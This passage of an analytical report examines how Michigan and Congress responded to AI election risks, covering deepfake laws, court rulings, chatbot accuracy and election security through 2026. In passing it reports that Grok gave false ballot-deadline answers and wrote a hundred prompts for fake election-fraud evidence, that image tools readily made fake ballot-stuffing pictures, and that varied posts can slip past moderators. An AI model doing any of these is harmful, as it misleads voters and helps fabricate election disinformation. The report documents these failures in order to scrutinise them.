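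Such videos were a weak test of the labelling law, because few viewers would think they were real and the law exempts satire. By mid-July the Department of State, which Benson headed, had received one complaint about a missing label, concerning an advertisement against Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress. The group behind the advertisement denied using AI, and Michigan Advance found no strong sign of AI when it ran the video through two detection tools.

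The complaint exposed a disagreement over the law's reach. The act's definition of a political advertisement includes those about candidates for federal office, but the department was not applying the labelling rule to federal candidates because the wider campaign finance law excludes them from its definition of a candidate. It was still considering whether the rule might cover other groups' spending on federal races. On the department's reading, Michigan's labelling law left a gap in the federal races that the federal bill was meant to cover.

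A more serious case arose before a state Senate primary on 3 February 2026. Unlabelled videos falsely showed Jason Tunney, a married Republican candidate, kissing another man, and a fake website presented him as backed by a transgender group. The attorney general's office told Michigan News Source that it had no open investigation, though Tunney said the state police had one. He later sued a right-wing media personality for $150,000, according to MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. The deepfake act provides for court orders, not damages, so a claim for money has to rest on another law.

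Jackson (2026) reported in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that the law had been used only once, in a lawsuit by a state Senate candidate, presumably Tunney. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican co-sponsor, credited the law with preventing convincing fakes of candidates saying damaging things. It may have deterred some campaigns, but campaigns may also simply have preferred jokes. Nesbitt labelled videos that were obviously fake, while whoever posted the Tunney videos, which most needed labels, ignored the rule.

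### The Senate bills

At the March 2024 hearing, Klobuchar described three bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the ban Benson supported, makes exceptions for satire and parody. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, which Klobuchar had introduced the week before with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski, would require labels on advertisements substantially generated by AI. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, written with Susan Collins, would make the Election Assistance Commission issue guidelines for election offices. In arguing for that last bill, Klobuchar said she had asked ChatGPT about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and received a made-up address.

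The Rules Committee approved all three bills on 15 May 2024, the guidelines bill by 11 votes to 0 and the other two by 9 to 2. On 31 July Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and the labelling bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected. The bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in March 2025. In May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Michigan Department of Attorney General (2025) joined other states in opposing the moratorium and cited Michigan's limits on AI in political campaigns. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill. Congress had still set no national standard for election deepfakes by August 2026, when Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026)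 described a patchwork of state rules.

### Free speech and labels

Huddleston's warning about broad labelling rules applies to Benson's webinar proposal, because requiring a disclaimer on every communication that involved AI would mean labelling even an AI-translated leaflet about polling hours. Michigan avoided most of this problem by limiting its rule to paid advertisements made wholly or substantially with AI. Klobuchar said she had narrowed her labelling bill after similar advice.

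It is less certain whether labels help. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, told Jackson that research shows voters usually do not notice disclaimers in advertisements. He preferred rules against deception, whether it involves AI, Photoshop or an actor.

Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) developed that argument in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, published on the day of the midterm elections. They wrote that if a law defines AI narrowly, a liar can switch tools, and if it defines AI broadly, it covers ordinary photo editing. They added that courts are sceptical of any law against deceptive political speech because the First Amendment generally protects even lies. Klobuchar replies that her bill exempts satire. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, which helped write Michigan's law, also accepts that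 free speech allows only "certain measured ways" of regulating deepfakes.

Several courts have sided with the objectors. A federal court permanently struck down California's ban in 2025 because it covered parody and was broader than necessary. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's ban, finding that it restricted protected political speech based on its content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Hawaii had allowed deepfakes that carried a disclaimer, but Park held that a forced disclaimer would itself change the speaker's message (quoted in Acts Social). In September another federal judge restricted enforcement of Montana's disclosure law (Ambarian, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban, but it relied on the challenger's 16-month delay in asking (Bloomberg Law,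 *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

None of these decisions binds courts in Michigan. The state's deepfake offence requires knowledge, intent and likely harm, which makes it narrower than Hawaii's, which covered material that merely risked harming a candidate. Michigan's disclaimer exemption is more vulnerable because Park's reasoning would apply to it too, and the Montana case suggests that the separate labelling rule could also be vulnerable.

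The Biden robocall shows the opposite danger, that older laws may not cover a deepfake. New Hampshire charged the consultant behind it with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Powers Gardner and Cleland still opposed a special law for AI. They wanted a narrow offence of knowingly lying about when, where or how to vote, and noted that the court in the California case had suggested such a law could survive. Norden proposed a similar offence at the forum.

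## What became of the five warnings and requests by December 2026

Three years after the forum, the United States still had no federal law on the use of AI in elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarised a meeting of researchers held days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. One of the researchers, Lia Merivaki of Washington State University, advised states and local officials to write their own rules because Congress had not. Benson's forecasts are harder to judge than her requests, because it is rarely possible to tell from a false text message whether a person or a program wrote it.

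### False claims about polling places

No documented case has surfaced of anyone using AI to spread a false claim about a Michigan polling place, in 2024 or 2026. In WKAR's August 2024 radio interview, *Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson talks poll worker safety*, the presenter asked Benson whether she had seen AI used to impersonate candidates or officials. She said yes, but her example was a US intelligence warning about Iranian interference in Michigan, and she did not say that Iran had used AI.

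Elsewhere in 2024, the best-known attempt to use AI to keep people from voting was the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. Doppelganger, a Russian operation, also promoted some of its websites with AI-made advertisements, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Three weeks before the election, the Council judged that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared, and that people treated most of them as memes. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reached a similar conclusion and reported that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. Such precautions may have prevented some harm, or the danger may have been smaller than experts feared.

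On election day in 2026, Georgia had an incident very close to Benson's own example. Officials in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, said that voters had reported false texts about changes to their polling places. According to Associated Press' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026), election watchdogs did not know who had sent the texts or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, told voters to check their location on the state's website (95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026)). Neither outlet linked the texts to AI, and such texts can be written without it. The incident supports Benson's warning about false polling-place information more than her claim that AI would multiply the danger.

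Researchers know far more about AI in political advertising, because the advertisements are public. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks them, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million in the 2026 campaign, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported these figures and the project's view that its count was almost certainly too low. One of the advertisements showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Celebrate 9/11."

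The dollar value does not measure whether anyone believed the advertisements. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, noted that James Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. One victory is weak evidence that the fakes didn't sway voters, since Talarico might have won by more without them. These findings are also of little use in judging Benson's first warning, because people who track advertisements cannot see private texts. A campaign of the kind she described could go uncounted unless voters reported it.

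The tools for such a campaign existed. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, described tests that the Brennan Center, where Norden works, ran between February and August 2026. Every image, video or audio tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. Most chatbots failed to recognise fakes as AI-made, even ones they had generated. When the team repeated some tests in October, ChatGPT consistently returned cartoons instead of realistic pictures, but Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images.

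The researchers also asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for fake evidence of election fraud, which someone could then feed into any image generator. Most refused, but Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them all, Norden told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. This supports Benson's point about volume. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee and critic of the company, similarly told Xinhua that a propagandist can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past the moderators.

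In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, worried less about people believing fakes than about dishonest people dismissing real material as fake. Suspicion of real material could also hamper an election office that had to move a polling place after a flood. Benson's statement did not consider this risk.

### Longer sentences for using AI

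The Justice Department partly met Benson's request for heavier penalties. In a speech at Oxford in February 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco promised that federal prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences when the misuse of AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. Judges still decided the sentences, however, and a later administration could drop the policy without approval from Congress. No case has surfaced in which prosecutors applied the policy to false information about voting.

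More basically, a longer sentence requires a conviction, and the Mackey decision of 2025 showed that prosecutors may not get one. If one person sent the Fulton County texts alone, prosecutors could not charge the sender under the conspiracy law used unsuccessfully against Mackey, whether or not the sender had used AI.

Benson seemed to think Michigan had filled this gap. She told WKAR that the state had made it a crime to intentionally use AI "to spread misinformation about our elections" and required a disclaimer on any communication developed with AI. Both descriptions are broader than the laws, which probably would not cover an AI-written text about a flooded polling place.

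### Grok and Section 230

After Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, falsely told users that the deadline for changing the names on the ballot had passed in several states, including Benson's own state of Michigan. *Elon Musk’s Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024) summarised the error as telling people that Vice President Kamala Harris could not replace Biden at the head of the Democratic ticket.

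Benson and the secretaries of state of Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington signed a letter to Musk about Grok on 5 August. They asked him to have Grok send people with questions about elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. In response, X changed Grok within weeks, without a new law or a lawsuit, so that it referred them to Vote.gov, a federal site.

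Grok had generated the false answer itself, and Benson believed Section 230 did not protect such output. But nobody appears to have tested this in court. It is also hard to see who could have sued, because a voter who read the answer in July had more than three months to learn the truth.

By 2026 chatbots were fairly reliable on the practical questions. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, checked their answers about when, where and how to vote, and who could vote. Bode and Groome reported that most such answers were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. At least one answer in twenty was therefore wrong, and a mistake on these subjects can keep someone from voting. Only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. In a survey by a political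 consultants' foundation, which Xinhua cited, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine.

Congress did not clarify who is liable for these errors. In December 2023 Hawley sought unanimous consent in the Senate to pass his and Blumenthal's bill on Section 230 and AI, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. The courts had not settled the question either.

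The answer may matter little, judging by one early case. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after its chatbot ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230.

### Other languages and WhatsApp

Benson's requests about language got the weakest response. No company is known to have promised that its safeguards worked equally well in every language, and Meta is not known to have publicly explained why its voter suppression rules left out WhatsApp. No known campaign has used AI translation to mislead language-minority voters about how to vote.

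Meta and X cut back one of the safeguards Benson wanted them to extend. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that by May 2026 both had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, though they still labelled some AI-generated content. At the forum, Potts had cited Meta's fact-checking partners as evidence of its efforts. User notes are likely to work best in languages that many volunteers read, and they don't cover private WhatsApp messages.

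In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, urged platforms to renew the election safety commitments they had made for 2024. The article also described Factchequeado, a fact-checking network that supplies reliable news in Spanish to partner outlets. Such groups can correct false claims they have seen, but they do not control the platforms that carry those claims.

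Greene's tests came close to the comparison Benson had wanted, although they measured chatbots rather than social media safeguards. The chatbots were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The language of the question also affected whether Google showed an AI summary. Because accuracy did not fall in the same way in Chinese, corporate neglect of languages other than English does not fully explain the problem. Benson's demand for equal performance was still unmet for Spanish speakers, the country's largest language minority, and researchers could now measure the gap.

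### Threats to election workers

Benson herself was the target of two swatting attacks in August 2024. In a swatting attack, a caller reports a false emergency so that armed police rush to someone's home. Both candidates for Michigan's open Senate seat were swatted too. Benson told WKAR that she expected attacks on election officials to become more frequent and severe before November, and that they might include AI-cloned voices. She did not say that the callers in her own case had used a cloned voice.

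The evidence that AI has made threats worse remains thin. In August 2026 Norden told Hendrix that officials increasingly faced threats of violence because of misinformation, and that part of this was related to AI and to conspiracy theories it supported, but he gave no figures. Benson had feared that people would use AI to write threats in bulk, whereas Norden described a less direct route, in which people become angry after believing a false story. His team's tests gave mixed evidence on whether AI supports such stories. All six chatbots rejected every election conspiracy theory the researchers put to them, even under repeated questioning, but the image tools readily made fake evidence for the same theories.

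Michigan acted on this warning faster than on any of the others. House Bills 4129 and 4130, on threats to election workers, had passed the state House just before the forum and were law by March 2024. Michigan Secretary of State's *Secretary Benson testifies at US Senate Rules Committee hearing* (2024) quotes Benson's description of the offence as threatening or intimidating an election official with the specific intent of interfering with the official's duties. This covers threats written by AI, but it may not cover someone who only wants to frighten an official after the count is over.

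Benson wanted Congress to create a similar federal crime, but it does not appear to have done so by December 2026. Federal law already prohibits threats sent across state lines, so a special offence would mainly make the protection of election workers explicit and could set heavier penalties.

Benson's department provided some of the protection without legislation. It ran exercises around the state in which clerks, police and emergency services rehearsed their response to a threat, and it set up lines of communication between them. By her own account, Michigan had recruited close to 80,000 new election workers and had no shortages, which suggests that intimidation had not left polling stations understaffed.

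### Voter rolls

No documented case has borne out the fear that AI would drive mass removals of voters, although mass challenges continued. In late October 2026, nearly 7,000 voters in Fulton County faced challenges to their residency, and many did not know (Proctor (2026), in *Fulton election office reviews residency of nearly 7,000 voters*). On 2 November, the day before the election, civil rights advocates and local officials agreed that these voters could cast regular ballots (Proctor (2026), in *Fulton County election board clears 7,000 challenged voters*).

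The Fulton dispute does not confirm what Nelson had told senators about AI and mass challenges in Georgia, because nobody has shown that the challengers used AI, and an ordinary database can produce thousands of doubtful matches. But the dispute supports Benson's point about timing. If a law had already set out what evidence a challenger needs, it might have spared those voters a week of uncertainty, whatever software produced the list.

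A larger dispute concerned who could obtain the voter rolls. President Trump's Justice Department demanded detailed voter data from 30 states and the District of Columbia and sued states that refused. Benson refused to hand over Michigan voters' birthdates, partial Social Security numbers and driver's licence numbers, according to Raw Story's *Court blocks Trump DOJ's attempt to access blue state's voter rolls* (2026). A federal district court dismissed the department's suit against Michigan, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal 2–1 on 24 June 2026. It was the first appeals court to rule on these demands, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026).

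The court declined to rehear the case in August (Daily Press, *Federal court denies request to rehear dismissal of DOJ lawsuit*, 2026). The dispute could still reach the Supreme Court (Harding, *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*, 2026).

This dispute was about access to data, not AI. It bears on Benson's warning because anyone who wants to check voters automatically on a national scale needs such data. Birthdates and identity numbers can make matching more accurate by distinguishing people who share a name, but they also let whoever holds them challenge far more voters at once. Benson had not wanted to leave disputes over AI and the rolls to the courts, but the courts ruled in her favour on the narrower question of access more than four months before the vote.

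### Cybersecurity money and services

Benson had asked for renewed federal investment, but federal support shrank. The Election Assistance Commission's election security grants to states fell from $75 million in 2023 to $55 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025. Split among all the states and territories, $15 million would pay for little more than one or two specialists in each.

The loss of services may have hurt more. After Russia tried to get into election systems in 2016, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began offering election offices training and free security services, and officials exchanged warnings about threats through a federally supported centre. Norden told Hendrix that the Trump administration had dismantled much of this in a year and a half. He doubted that new money would quickly restore it, because many election officials no longer trusted the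 federal government and the people they had worked with were gone.

States replaced some of what they had lost. Norden also pointed to an older improvement, the paper record of every vote that now exists almost everywhere outside Louisiana. Paper helped on election day in 2026, when a programming error in Westchester County, New York, stopped machines from accepting ballots. Voters put their completed ballots in bags for officials to count later. The Associated Press found no credible evidence of sabotage, although people online quickly accused Democrats of cheating. Paper ballots can still be counted when machines fail, but they cannot restore a voter registration database that an attacker has locked.

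Benson feared that an AI-aided attack would freeze a state's election systems, but no such attack is known to have happened. A county clerk's office with no security staff of its own would have had less federal help with one in 2026 than in 2023.
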